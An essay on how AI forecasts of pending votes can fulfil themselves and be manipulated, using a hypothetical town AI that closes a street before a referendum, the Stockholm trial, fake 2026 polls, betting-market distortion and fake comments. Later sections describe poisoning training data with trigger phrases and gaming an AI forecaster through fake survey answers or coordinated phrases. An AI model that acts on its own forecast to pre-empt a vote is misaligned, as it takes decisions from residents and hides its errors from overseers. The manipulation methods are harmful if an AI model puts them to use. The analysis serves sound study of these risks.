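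Some people also prefer an existing arrangement even when changing it would take no money or effort. One explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Someone who opposed closing the street because of the lost parking may later oppose reopening it because of the lost quiet. Coate and Morris accept that this can happen but point out that it's hard to predict what people will regard as the status quo. Six weeks may be too short for people to see a closed street that way.

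An early closure may also suggest that the matter is settled. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) cites research by Schade and Baum in which people were more favourable to a road-pricing scheme if they believed it was inevitable. But acting before a vote can cause resentment. When Stockholm decided to try charging drivers, opponents most often argued that the scheme lacked democratic legitimacy, because the mayor had promised not to introduce it.

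Living with the arrangement can change votes in either direction. Coate and Morris describe a result by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik, in which voters reject a reform they would support once it was in place, because they don't know in advance who will gain. Suppose 240 of the town's 600 voters know they would gain from closing the street. Of the other 360, 120 would gain and 240 would lose the same amount, but none of them knows which group she is in. Each has only a one-in-three chance of gaining, so all 360 vote against closure and it loses. If the AI closes the street first, the 120 who gain discover that they like it, and closure wins 360 to 240.

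Living with the closure can also turn voters against it and make the forecast wrong. In the earlier example, voters' values run from −52 to +48. If six weeks of traffic jams on the side streets lower every value by 8, only 45% vote for closure, even if reopening would take 5 hours of everyone's time. A short trial may be especially likely to have this effect, because the disruption comes immediately and people may need months to find new routes.

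### Stockholm's trial

Stockholm tried out a congestion charge from January to July 2006, charging drivers to cross the boundary of the inner city, and in September residents voted on whether to keep it. Eliasson analysed surveys that asked people how they would vote. Among those with an opinion, support was 43% in 2004 and 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It was 53% in April 2006, after four months of charges, and 53% in the referendum. Support later rose to 68% in 2011.

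The surveys before the referendum covered the whole county, where support was about 3 points lower than in the city, so support in the city probably rose by about 16 points. The Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) reports a smaller rise, from 43% just before the trial to 53% in the vote.

The difficulty of reversing the charge can't explain much of this, because the authorities switched it off before the vote. Residents were voting on whether to bring it back. According to TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, traffic almost returned to its earlier level once the charge ended.

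Eliasson found that the rise in support for the charge can't be explained just by people seeing it work. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% during the trial, but people's beliefs about the effect on congestion changed too little to account for the rise, and support grew even among those who thought the charge had no effect. Among drivers who often paid it, support rose from a low of 15% to 53% in 2011. Eliasson also discusses loss aversion, fears that didn't come true and a calmer public debate, and concludes that no single explanation is conclusive.

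Comparisons with other cities suggest that the trial mattered. Edinburgh voted before any charge took effect, and a clear majority rejected it, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*. Eliasson reports that attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, were similar to those in Stockholm before the trial. But support in Stockholm had fallen by 9 points before the trial, while people argued about the charge, and some of that support might have returned without the trial.

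Opponents of Stockholm's congestion charge had asked for the referendum because they were confident of winning, and surveys before the trial suggested they would. Stockholm's politicians did not base the trial on a forecast of the vote. An AI that based its interim default on the expected verdict would have left the charge off. The charge might then have lost, as it did in Edinburgh, and the AI's forecast would have looked correct without anyone learning that a majority might support the charge after trying it.

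### What courts do before they rule

Courts face a similar problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that typically stops one side from doing something until the court decides the case. American judges partly forecast their own final ruling when they consider such a request, because they weigh how likely the person asking is to win, along with the harm that granting or refusing the order could cause and the public interest.

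Lynch (2014) argues in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions* that this forecast can influence the ruling. Suppose a judge refuses an injunction because the claimant seems likely to lose, and the claimant then suffers irreversible harm. To rule for the claimant later, the judge would have to accept that the refusal had allowed an unlawful injury. Lynch expects that pressure to bias judges towards their first view. He predicts, in a passage quoted in Cogdill's *The Law of Vibes* (2024), that claimants will win less often after a refusal than if they had never asked for an injunction.

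In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray (2026) argues that a judge who publicly predicts the outcome of a case finds it harder to learn from the rest of it. Bray compares this to filling out an exam before studying the material.

Immigration appeals provide some evidence about early rulings. The US government can deport someone whose appeal is still pending unless the court orders a stay, and the test for a stay is almost the same as the one for an injunction. According to Cogdill, *Justice on the Fly* (Marouf, Kagan and Gill, 2014), a study of how courts handle stay requests, covered 1,646 cases, and courts had refused a stay in about half of the appeals that immigrants eventually won. A report from NYU School of Law found that many people who win after being deported have no way to return, so refusing a stay can keep someone out of the country even after they win.

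These figures show that judges can rule against their own earlier decision, but not whether refusing a stay made them less likely to allow an appeal, because nobody knows how the same appeals would have ended without an early ruling. Judges may also have refused some stays for reasons other than expecting the appeal to fail. Cogdill notes that if lock-in exists, the figures undercount mistaken refusals, since some appeals that deserved to succeed will have failed.

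Lock-in of this kind applies to people who have to justify their own earlier decision. The town's residents did not close the street, so they have no earlier decision to justify. The argument would fit better if the council had approved the AI's interim closure and later had to vote on making it permanent.

### Why the record hides the mistake

In the town's case, the record shows that the AI forecast a win for closure and that closure won. The mistake would be visible only if real support had been too low for the early closure to raise it to a majority. With 44% real support, the 5 points added by the early closure would give closure 49%, and the forecast would fail. With real support between 45% and 50%, the added points make the forecast come true, so these smaller errors don't appear in the record.

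Acting on a forecast before the vote can make an AI look much more accurate than it is. Suppose the AI forecasts a win for closure in 100 towns and closes the street in all of them before the vote. Without the early closures, support would be spread evenly between 42% and 58%, so closure would win in only 50 towns and the forecasts would be no better than a coin toss. If closing the street early adds 5 points to support in every town, closure wins in about 81. Retraining the AI on these results would reinforce a forecasting method that doesn't work.

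The AI could discover the problem only by leaving the street open in some towns where it expects closure to win. If it did this in 20 of the 100 towns, chosen at random, closure would win in about 10 of them, compared with about 65 of the other 80. The choice would have to be random because towns where the AI had another reason to hold back might have voted differently anyway.

A similar problem may affect courts. Kim (2026) argues in *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking* that a claimant who is wrongly refused an injunction has a weaker bargaining position and is more likely to settle on poor terms. If the claimant settles, the case never reaches a trial that could correct the mistake. A claimant who wrongly gets an injunction is less willing to settle, so a trial is more likely to correct the error. Someone who studied only trials would see many of the wrongly granted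 injunctions and few of the wrongly refused ones.

Asking voters afterwards whether the interim arrangement changed their minds is unreliable. In Stockholm, the share of all respondents who intended to vote for the charge rose from 30% in 2005 to 49% in 2006. But when people were asked in a 2007 survey whether their attitude had changed during 2006, only 13% said they had become more positive. Many seem to have forgotten that they had held a different view.

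Trying both arrangements would not fully solve the problem either. Bray suggests a court could switch an injunction on and off at regular intervals and watch what happens. The AI could likewise open and close the street in alternate weeks. Residents and the AI would learn a lot about traffic and trade, but not how the town would have voted if the AI had left the street alone.

### Doesn't leaving the street open influence the vote too?

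The AI can't avoid influencing the vote just by doing nothing. *Preliminary Injunctions in Public Law* (Lynch, 2023) describes a lawsuit over a power line near historic Jamestown, Virginia. The court refused to stop construction while the case continued. The opponents eventually won, but by then the towers were standing, and the court let them stay.

Leaving the main street open also favours one side if closing it takes up residents' time. In the first example, closing an open street took no time. Suppose it takes 5 hours from every resident, the same as reopening a closed one. Then only the 43% of people with values above 5 would vote to close an open street.

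The table compares three interim defaults when real support is 48%, on the assumption that closing the street only at weekends requires half the changes. Moving from there to a fully closed or fully open street therefore takes 2.5 hours.

| Interim default | Cost of full closure | Cost of full opening | Vote for closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the street open | 5 | 0 | 43% |
| Close it at weekends | 2.5 | 2.5 | 48% |
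| Close it completely | 0 | 5 | 53% |

An AI that acts on its forecast produces the 43% or the 53% result, depending on which side it expects to win. An AI that acts on its own view of what makes a good street produces whichever result favours the side it agrees with. The 10-point gap between the two results corresponds to twice the switching cost, as in Coate and Morris's model.

Whether leaving the street open counts as neutral depends on the baseline. If switching were free, 48% of residents would choose closure. Compared with that result, leaving the street open and closing it before the vote each shift the vote by 5 points. But voters are entitled to count the cost of closing the street, which existed before the AI acted, whereas the AI created the cost of reopening it. If the baseline is the street as the AI found it, the undisturbed result is 43%, and closing the street before the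 vote shifts it by 10 points.

Following the forecast may still let the better-supported side win more often. Suppose that in many towns real support for closure is within 5 points of 50%, and closure is ahead in half of them. If the AI always leaves the street open, closure loses in every town, so the side with less support wins in half of them. If the AI follows its forecasts and they name the better-supported side 70% of the time, the side with less support wins in only 30%. But the AI's forecast then decides every one of these referendums, and all its forecasts come true, including the 30% that named the side with less support.

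In this example, the better-supported side always wins with weekend closure, and the AI doesn't need a forecast to choose it. Real compromises will rarely balance the costs so exactly. Residents might also dislike an arrangement that changes twice a week, and they may learn little from it about full closure.

Bray's account of injunctions suggests comparing defaults by which later choices they would rule out. In this view, an injunction is mainly meant to stop either side from using the delay to narrow the court's options, so whether the damage would be permanent matters more than a forecast of the ruling. If a developer were about to build a car park entrance on the main street, the council might have good reason to delay the work until after the referendum, even if the AI expected closure to lose.

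Brooks (2023) takes nearly the opposite view of injunctions, arguing that judges who weigh anything besides the legal merits mostly replace the law with their own ideas about efficiency. An AI that compares the burdens of reversal faces a version of this objection, because it has to decide how much a shopkeeper's lost trade counts against a neighbour's quiet. But residents can inspect and dispute an estimate of what reopening the street would cost, which they can't do in the same way with a forecast of their vote if acting on the forecast changes the result.

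## Who can gain by manipulating the forecaster, and how?

If a forecast can change votes, changing the forecast is a way to campaign. If the AI also acts on its forecasts, people who manipulate them can benefit even before the vote. Suppose the town's AI estimates that 48% of voters support closing the main street, and it raises bollards to close the street whenever its estimate is above 50%. If supporters push the estimate up to 51%, the street closes the next morning and stays closed until the vote. They may also win a vote they would have lost, because reopening a closed street has drawbacks.

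A manipulator gains much less from the same distortion if the AI only announces its forecast. At the rate found in the experiment with random poll figures, raising the figure from 48% to 51% would add two or three votes for closure out of 600. It could even reduce the vote for closure, if supporters relax or voters sympathise with the losing side. Someone who manipulates an announced forecast therefore has to guess how voters will react, whereas both sides know which way to push an estimate that the AI acts on.

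That reward exists only near the threshold. If the AI's estimate were 40%, adding 3 points would leave the street open. But an estimate near 50% usually means a close vote, which is when campaigns have the most reason to cheat.

People who don't care whether the street closes can profit too. Someone who buys bets on closure before the AI's forecast rises may be able to sell them for more afterwards.

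### A fabricated poll and a suspended campaign

On 29 June 2026, a new firm called Wedgewood Polls published a survey of Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate. It put Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, at 9%, behind Abdul El-Sayed at 46% and Haley Stevens at 39%. McMorrow suspended her campaign on 5 July, a month before the primary. On 20 October, according to Ynetnews, Wedgewood admitted that it had fabricated most of its surveys.

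McMorrow said after the poll came out, donations dried up, volunteers lost heart and reporters kept asking whether she would withdraw. Jennifer Holdsworth, a strategist who ran a political action committee supporting her, said several donors had used the poll to justify withdrawing their money. But some of them may have wanted to withdraw it anyway. McMorrow's side was also being outspent by about $80 million, and other polls showed her behind. Corwin Smidt, a political scientist quoted in WKAR's *Reveal of fraudulent polling firm revives conversations about the value of polls* (2026), doubts that one poll can explain the collapse.

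One of those other polls, by the established firm Susquehanna, also had McMorrow in third place, but with 49% of voters undecided, according to WEMU's *McMorrow, other Michigan politicos react to fake poll scandal*. Wedgewood had only 6% undecided. If Wedgewood had been right, McMorrow would have risen from 9% to just 15% by winning every undecided voter. Susquehanna's figures left the race open. The false figure for undecided voters may have done more damage than the 9%, because it gave donors reason to think more money couldn't help.

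McMorrow said the poll also contradicted her campaign's private surveys, so she had some reason to doubt it, but donors and volunteers usually don't see such surveys. The fake poll probably made it harder for her to continue, but nobody can show that she would have stayed in the race without it, let alone won.

Wedgewood said it had been running an experiment to expose how little checking pollsters face, but only after the election site FiftyPlusOne had asked it about suspicious data. It had also been collecting donations for its polls. Talking Points Memo's *New Entrant Pollster Was Publishing All Fake Polls* suggested that the motive was betting, politics or both, but stressed that such theories were tentative. Smidt explained that a pollster others find credible can bet on its own polls, because it knows what the next one will show and can buy contracts before publishing it, then sell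 them within a day of publication.

### How the fake polls passed the checks

Before using Wedgewood's polls, FiftyPlusOne asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewed the firm's methods, according to a statement quoted in PJ Media's *A Pollster Just Admitted Faking Its Numbers, and The Fallout Is Huge!* (2026). The New York Times asked similar questions.

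An early failure didn't disqualify Wedgewood either. In June, it had John Fleming 4 points ahead in a Louisiana Republican runoff that Julia Letlow won by about 14, according to Blaze News' *DON'T TRUST THE POLLS* (2026). Honest pollsters sometimes miss badly too, so one bad result is weak evidence of fraud.

A survey of Mississippi's Senate race finally exposed Wedgewood. It showed the Democrat, Scott Colom, only 4 points behind in a Republican state. After a tip, FiftyPlusOne asked for the individual responses, which Wedgewood claimed to have collected through the survey platform Pollfish. The sample looked unusually representative for that platform. FiftyPlusOne then paid for its own Mississippi poll on Pollfish, using the same questionnaire, and compared the two files. The genuine data had patterns in the respondents' identification codes and answer times that Wedgewood's data lacked.

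FiftyPlusOne detected the fraud from technical traces, not from the percentages, which were plausible. A forger who knew about those traces might have copied them too.

Two months earlier, a cruder hoax did not get as far. A firm called Median Strategies, with about 20 followers, began posting on 9 August 2026 and soon published a poll in which Karen Bass led Nithya Raman by almost 12 points in the runoff for mayor of Los Angeles. Bass's campaign shared the poll as a sign of momentum, and the California Post reported it. On 17 August, after repeated questions from the Los Angeles Times, Median admitted that the poll was fake (*Poll showing Bass leading Raman by double digits was bogus, company says*, 2026). The Guardian's *Website behind widely shared fake election polls run by 21-year-old* (2026) identified the person behind Median, who said he had wanted to see how easily fake polls could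 spread.

The New York Times and FiftyPlusOne excluded Median's polls because the firm did not answer their questions. In AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026), FiftyPlusOne's head of research, Mary Radcliffe, warned that Median could have invented plausible answers. Wedgewood had already done so, and its polls were in her site's database at the time.

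### How far did the false data move forecasts?

The New York Times removed 15 Wedgewood polls from its tracker, and the forecasting company Decision Desk HQ removed 17. Decision Desk HQ said removing them did not change its projected seat totals or either party's chance of controlling the House or Senate. When The Economist took the polls out of its model, the Democrats' chance of winning in Mississippi fell from 7.1% to 5.5%. If the model's forecast of the margin had a standard deviation of 6 points, that drop would correspond to a shift of less than one point in the margin.

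The forecaster Nate Silver also reported small effects, according to The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026). Wedgewood's figures were about 1 point better for Democrats than the consensus. After Silver removed them, El-Sayed's lead in the Michigan general election fell from 3.6 to 3.0 points, partly because Silver also added a less favourable poll.

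Averaging polls limits the damage one bad poll can do. If an average gives ten polls equal weight and one is wrong by 10 points, the average moves by only 1 point. Averaging protects less when there are fewer polls. But even in Mississippi, where Wedgewood's was apparently the only poll of the race since August, the forecast chance moved by less than 2 points.

McMorrow's donors, by contrast, were reacting to a single poll. An AI forecaster could resemble either the donors or The Economist's model, depending on how it weighs what it reads. It can also count one false poll several times. Suppose the town's AI averages a poll, a betting market and the local newspaper's prediction. If the traders and journalists both took their figures from the poll, and the poll is off by 3 points, the average is also off by 3 points, even though the AI seems to have three sources that agree.

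A campaign can distort a polling average without inventing any data. In the week of the Median hoax, Morris described two firms that had polled for campaigns while presenting the results as non-partisan public surveys. FiftyPlusOne requires pollsters to disclose such clients so that it can flag the polls for readers. This matters partly because a campaign can choose which polls to release. Suppose each poll has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A campaign that commissions five polls and publishes only the best one will overstate its support by about 3.5 points on average, which would be enough to raise the bollards in the town.

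### What it takes to move a betting market

The best-documented attempt to move an election market took place on Intrade, an exchange based in Ireland, during the 2012 US presidential election. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed almost 300,000 transactions in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* and found that one trader had placed about a quarter of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost nearly $7 million.

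On Election Day, this trader offered to sell tens of thousands of contracts on Barack Obama at a price that implied a 70% chance of winning. The price could not rise until other traders had bought all of them. At 7:30 pm, that would have cost more than $100,000, and traders could not transfer new money to Intrade at short notice. Obama's price stayed near 70% on Intrade for several hours while it rose on Betfair, a rival exchange. At about 9 pm, as voting ended in the last swing state, the trader stopped and Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's.

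Rothschild and Sethi could not identify the trader or prove a motive. Someone who expected Romney to win could have bought the same bet for less on Betfair, although Betfair was harder for Americans to use. The bet would have been a poor hedge against stock market losses, because share prices that year didn't move with the candidates' chances in the expected way. The remaining explanation is that the trader wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout among Romney's supporters. If so, the attempt probably failed, since anyone could see that Intrade's odds differed from Betfair's.

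Money is also concentrated in today's markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted $133 million in bets on the 2026 congressional races by 10 August. On Polymarket, the top 1% of accounts generated 68% of the volume, down from 83% in 2024, and ten accounts generated 17%. The real concentration may be higher, because one person can own several accounts.

Large bets aren't proof of manipulation. In October 2024, four accounts that had bet heavily on Donald Trump stood to receive about $46 million if he won, while Polymarket's odds favoured him and polls were tied. Conlin's *Polymarket says mystery Trump bettor is French national* reports that the company investigated and concluded that the trader behind the accounts was acting on personal views of the race. But an AI that read those odds as the judgement of a large crowd would have given one person's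 opinion too much weight, even though Trump went on to win.

### Do other traders correct the price?

The usual defence of betting markets is that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders. If someone pushes the price of closure from 48% to 51%, anyone who thinks 48% is right can profit by betting against closure, and their bets push the price back down.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website where people mostly bet for reputation and donations to charity. In 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by 5 points, lowered it by 5 points or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. A follow-up experiment, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

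The distortions lasted partly because traders learn from prices. Someone who sees a price of 51% may conclude that other people know something and raise their own estimate instead of betting against the price. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect the distortions lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, or where another website offered odds on the same question.

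The table compares this experiment with three other cases.

| Market | What the trader did | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Horse races, studied by Colin Camerer | Placed bets on random horses, then cancelled them | About 20 minutes |
| Intrade, 2012 | Held Obama's price near 70% on Election Day | Several hours |
| Manifold | Moved prices by 5 points | Partly visible after 60 days |
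| Kalshi, 2026 | Bet over $1 million on Spencer Pratt | 9 seconds |

The last figure, reported in KERA News' *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), comes from Kalshi, which has an interest in showing that its markets are hard to move. It may well be accurate for the Los Angeles mayoral primary, which attracted many traders. Kalshi also said its markets barely reacted to Median's fake poll. But in 2017, the singer Kid Rock's betting odds rose a lot after a dubious poll had him beating a Michigan senator, according to WEMU.

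Most election markets are much smaller than the one in Los Angeles. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 87% of markets had traded less than $10,000, and that in most of these a $100 bet would move the price by at least 5 cents on the dollar. A market on the town's referendum would be among the smallest.

Manifold's pricing formula shows how little such a market would cost to move. An automated dealer holds a stock of Yes shares, which pay $1 if closure wins, and No shares, which pay $1 if it loses. The formula is:

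price of Yes = No shares held ÷ (No shares held + Yes shares held)

Suppose the dealer holds 480 No shares and 520 Yes shares, so the price of Yes is 48 cents, which implies a 48% chance that closure will win. A buyer who spends $30 adds 30 shares of each kind to the dealer's stock, then takes out Yes shares until the product of the two quantities is the same as before. The buyer receives about 61 Yes shares, and the price rises to 51 cents. If the real chance is 48%, those shares are worth about $29 on average, so the buyer loses about $1 on average by raising the price above 50 cents.

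If the AI uses this price to decide whether to close the street early, the $30 bet could even make money. Suppose the early closure raises the chance that closure wins from 48% to 70%. The 61 shares are then worth about $42. Traders who understand this have no reason to push the price back down, because 51% is now too low. The usual defence of betting markets assumes that the price doesn't affect the event, and an AI that acts on the price breaks that assumption.

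If the AI checks the price once, at a predictable time, someone might be able to distort its forecast by moving the price for just a few seconds.

### What the AI reads

A campaign would have difficulty altering the turnout records that the town's AI uses, but it could easily produce comments at council meetings and messages from residents, which the AI also uses. Other forecasters also use surveys, text from the internet and simulated voters, each with its own weakness.

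A few fake survey answers can change the forecast in a close race. Suppose the AI surveys 200 residents and 96 of them (48%) support closure. If nine invented residents are added and all support it, the estimate rises to 50.2% and the AI closes the street. AI CERTs (2026), a company that sells AI certifications, describes research in which language models taking surveys passed 99.8% of quality checks. It also cites simulations in the journal PNAS in which a few dozen fake interviews could reverse the result of a national poll. Pollsters say their defences keep fraud below 2%. If 2% of the answers in the town were fake and all supported closure, they could raise an estimate of 48% only to about 49%, but they would change the AI's decision if real support was just above 49%.

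Informal online polls are much worse. Researchers led by Przemyslaw Grabowicz at UMass Amherst found that questionable votes, many of them possibly bought from troll farms, had skewed political polls on Twitter during the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. In 2020, these polls favoured Trump over Biden by 58% to 42% on average. Polls before the elections had about 50% more questionable votes than those after. This fits an attempt to influence voters, though interest in the polls may also have faded once the result was known.

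In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules on the equal treatment of internet traffic. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced about 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, and a college student had generated about 7.7 million opposing it. An AI that estimated public opinion by counting the comments would mostly have counted fakes from these two sources.

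Text on the internet can mislead an AI in two ways. If the AI searches the web before it forecasts, it may find something like the California Post's story about Median's poll and treat it as news. Someone could also try to plant text in a model's training data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, however much other text the model had learned from. Shifting a model's estimate of public opinion would probably be harder.

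Whoever runs a simulation of voters can repeat it with different wording and publish the result they like best. Cen and colleagues found that telling a model that the user is a Democrat can change its answers about an election, and small changes in the description of the voters might do the same. A campaign can run 50 versions for very little money. If the versions vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 50 will be about 6.7 points above the average, almost twice the distortion from choosing among five real polls. An investigator would find no bribed or false respondents.

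### Influence without fakes

Real residents can also push the AI's estimate in their favour, sometimes without lying. Suppose the AI surveys all 1,000 eligible residents, of whom 480 support closure. If 54% of each side answered, the estimate would be 48%. Now suppose a campaign for closure urges its supporters to respond, and 60% of them do, while the opponents' response rate stays at 54%. The AI receives answers from 288 supporters and 281 opponents, so its estimate rises to 50.6%. Every answer is true, and encouraging people to take part is ordinary campaigning.

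Exaggeration is harder to judge. In the earlier example, the strongest opponents of closure would give up 52 hours to keep the street open, and the strongest supporters would give up 48 hours to close it. An AI might account for how strongly people feel by adding up the hours on each side. Across the 600 voters, the hours against closure exceed the hours for it by 1,200. If 60 supporters each overstate their figure by 21 hours, they add 1,260 hours, and the total favours closure. The AI can't easily catch them, because nobody has to give up the hours they state.

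People who are bargaining often describe their positions in ways meant to influence others. A legislator may tell the party whip that she firmly opposes a bill because she hopes for a concession, and members of a central bank's committee may speak publicly to shift what markets expect. Shopkeepers who tell the AI that they will never accept closure may mean it at the time, then settle for later delivery hours. Their statement would mislead the AI about how they will vote, even though they weren't quite lying.

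An announced forecast gives people different reasons to exaggerate. Rothschild and Sethi cite a survey experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters, in which a party's level in the polls did not significantly affect voting intentions, but news that it was gaining did. Supporters of closure who understood this might hide their support in an early survey and declare it in a later one, so that closure appeared to be gaining.

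### Coordinating to change what the AI learns

A group can have more influence if its members coordinate changes to the model's training data. Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues developed a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). In one strategy, members add an unusual signal to their own data and pair it with the answer they want the model to give, so that the model learns to connect the two. A small group can succeed if the signal is rare in everyone else's data, because the group then supplies most of the examples that contain it.

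Suppose the town's AI learns to recognise supporters of closure by comparing residents' messages with their survey answers. Thirty residents agree to use the phrase "a street for strolling" in their messages and to tell the survey that they support closure. Only three other residents use the phrase, all of them opponents. The AI finds that 30 of the 33 people who use it, or 91%, support closure. If the group then gets the phrase into a hundred more messages, the AI may count about 91 of their writers as supporters, whatever they think.

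A common phrase would be much less effective. If 300 other residents already used it and half of them supported closure, adding the group would raise the share of supporters among the phrase's users only from 50% to 55%.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their theory by training a language model to identify people's skills from tens of thousands of résumés on a website for freelancers. Very small groups could substantially control the model's answers, much as the theory predicted. Forecasting a vote is a different task, though, and such a group would have less influence over a forecaster that relied mainly on turnout records and past results.

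The theory applies equally to workers resisting an unfair system and to a campaign trying to mislead a town. It doesn't cover what happens when an opposing group responds. If 30 opponents started using the phrase and said in the survey that they opposed closure, only 30 of its 63 users would be supporters. The AI could then infer almost nothing from the phrase, so neither group would gain much from using it.

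## How should an AI forecast a pending decision, if at all?

The surest way to keep a forecast from changing a vote is not to make one. If the town's AI refuses to estimate support for closing the main street, residents have no figure to follow or resist, and campaigns have no estimate to manipulate. But the council also can't use an estimate for harmless purposes, such as having road signs ready in time. The AI would have to refuse every time, because if it declined only when a vote looked close, residents could infer from a refusal that the vote was close.

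A sealed forecast preserves more of the benefit. The AI records its estimate, and nobody opens the file until officials have counted the votes. The council can then check the AI's accuracy on a vote that its forecast did not influence. To show that nobody altered the file, the AI can publish a digital fingerprint of it beforehand, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. The file should contain random text, because otherwise anyone could find the forecast by computing the fingerprint of every possible percentage.

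Sealing works only if the AI doesn't also act on the figure, because residents could then infer it from the state of the street.

### Who gains when a forecast stays secret?

The main objection to secrecy is that some people will have forecasts anyway. Suppose closure is heading for 48% of the town's 600 votes, and the bus operator could pay for leaflets that would persuade 20 opponents. It buys a private forecast, learns that 20 more votes would be enough, and pays for the leaflets. Closure wins 308 to 292. The shopkeepers would have printed leaflets too, but they couldn't afford a forecast and thought they were safely ahead. If the AI had published its 48% forecast, closure would have lost about two votes because of the figure itself, at the rate found in the experiment with random poll figures, but both sides would have known that the vote was close.

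Laws against publishing polls don't remove this advantage. France's *Loi n° 77-808 du 19 juillet 1977* (1977), reproduced by the country's polling regulator, the Commission des sondages, covers only published polls. A party can commission polls for its own use throughout a campaign, even on days when newspapers may not print any.

The AI's operator doesn't have to buy a forecast. If a council can see its AI's estimate but residents can't, it could move the referendum to a date that suits it better or quietly drop the plan. Secrecy also makes mistakes and fraud harder to find. FiftyPlusOne could investigate Wedgewood's fabricated polls because they were public, but a campaign that relies on a bad private poll may never learn that the poll was bad.

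Voters may also need a forecast to get what they want. Suppose the ballot offers three designs, and 260 residents want to keep the street open, 190 want full closure and 150 want weekend closure. Supporters of each kind of closure prefer the other kind to an open street. If they all vote for their favourite, the open street wins, although 340 of the 600 voters wanted some form of closure. A forecast would show supporters of weekend closure that their design is in third place, and full closure would win if 71 of them switched to it. But the forecast has to get the order right. If it wrongly put weekend closure second, supporters of full closure might switch instead.

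A forecast can also correct false beliefs about what other people think. If shopkeepers have covered the main street in posters against the closure, its supporters may wrongly think that few neighbours agree with them. In Switzerland, national polls seem to have corrected such beliefs among people whose municipalities didn't resemble the rest of the country.

Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, ask how the harm from publishing a forecast would differ from the harm from withholding it. For a vote, the comparison has to include the other forecasts people will see. An American who can't get a forecast from an AI can look at a betting market, but Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that four-fifths of Polymarket's congressional markets had fewer than 100 participating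 accounts. An AI that declines to forecast could therefore leave voters relying on a worse forecast. This argument for forecasting is weaker in a town where nobody else would forecast the vote.

### Legal blackouts on polls

Some governments ban the publication of polls only at the end of a campaign. France's 1977 law originally prohibited publishing polls, or commenting on them, in the week before a vote. *French Regulations on Publishing Opinion Polls Incompatible with Article 10* (Blocman, 2001) describes how a court rejected the ban. Prosecutors had charged the editor of the newspaper Le Parisien for publishing an analysis of a poll between two rounds of a parliamentary election. An appeal court ruled against him, reasoning that polls inform citizens but can also influence their votes. In September 2001 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, disagreed and held that the ban restricted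 freedom of expression more than was necessary in a democratic society.

Parliament then shortened the ban. In his report to the French Senate on the bill, Gélard (2002) noted that senators had already tried twice in recent months to limit it to the day before the vote and the day itself. The January 2017 version of the law had that two-day limit and a €75,000 fine for breaking the ban. Media may still repeat older polls if they give the original date and source.

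Canada banned the publication of polls in the last three days of a federal campaign. The government worried that a misleading poll could appear too late for anyone to answer it. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban five to three in *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998). The majority accepted that the aim was important and that the ban was rationally connected to it. But under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, a limit on speech must also restrict it as little as possible and do more good than harm.

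The ban failed both tests. The majority thought misleading polls would not harm many voters, and Canadian voters were not a vulnerable group in danger of manipulation. The government had not explained why it couldn't use a much milder measure, and the ban's doubtful benefits didn't outweigh the harm to free expression. According to Canada Watch's *Horse race of another kind* (1999), the majority called the idea of shielding voters from such information "gravely insulting".

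Canada now regulates election polls mostly by requiring disclosure. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), anyone who publishes a new poll during a campaign must say who sponsored it, who conducted it and when. The act also bans publishing new poll results on polling day until the polling stations close, according to an extract in *CANADA*, from Mexico's electoral court (Tribunal Electoral).

The evidence for short blackouts is thin. The Swiss polls that raised turnout usually came out 11 days before the vote, so neither France's current ban nor Canada's old one would have stopped them. A blackout can also help one side. In India, trailing parties did better where voters could still see polls, which suggests that the ban there favoured the leaders. The last legal poll can also become outdated. According to an early account from the Commission des sondages, critics said the one-week ban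 gave voters a false picture of opinion on polling day. If the last permitted forecast put closure ahead by 56% to 44% and its support then slipped to 51%, supporters might stay at home because they thought they were safe.

The case for a blackout is strongest on polling day, when news of a result can lead people who haven't voted yet to stay home, as it seems to have done in France's western overseas territories.

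A ban on polls might not cover an AI's forecast. French law defines a poll as a survey of a sample of people, and it treats simulated votes built from polls as polls too. The town's AI could fall outside this definition if it used only turnout records and residents' messages. An AI that simulates the election from published polls might be covered. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's private answer to one user would count as publication.

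Enforcement would be harder too. France's polling commission dealt with 514 polls in 2022, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission d'enquête concernant l'organisation des élections en France* (2025). Pollsters must give it the documents behind each poll, and its experts check every one within 24 to 48 hours. Its secretary general said a correction six months later would be useless. Such checks might have caught Wedgewood earlier. But the commission could not check millions of chatbot answers, each worded differently. It would have to test the chatbot instead, by asking it the same questions repeatedly.

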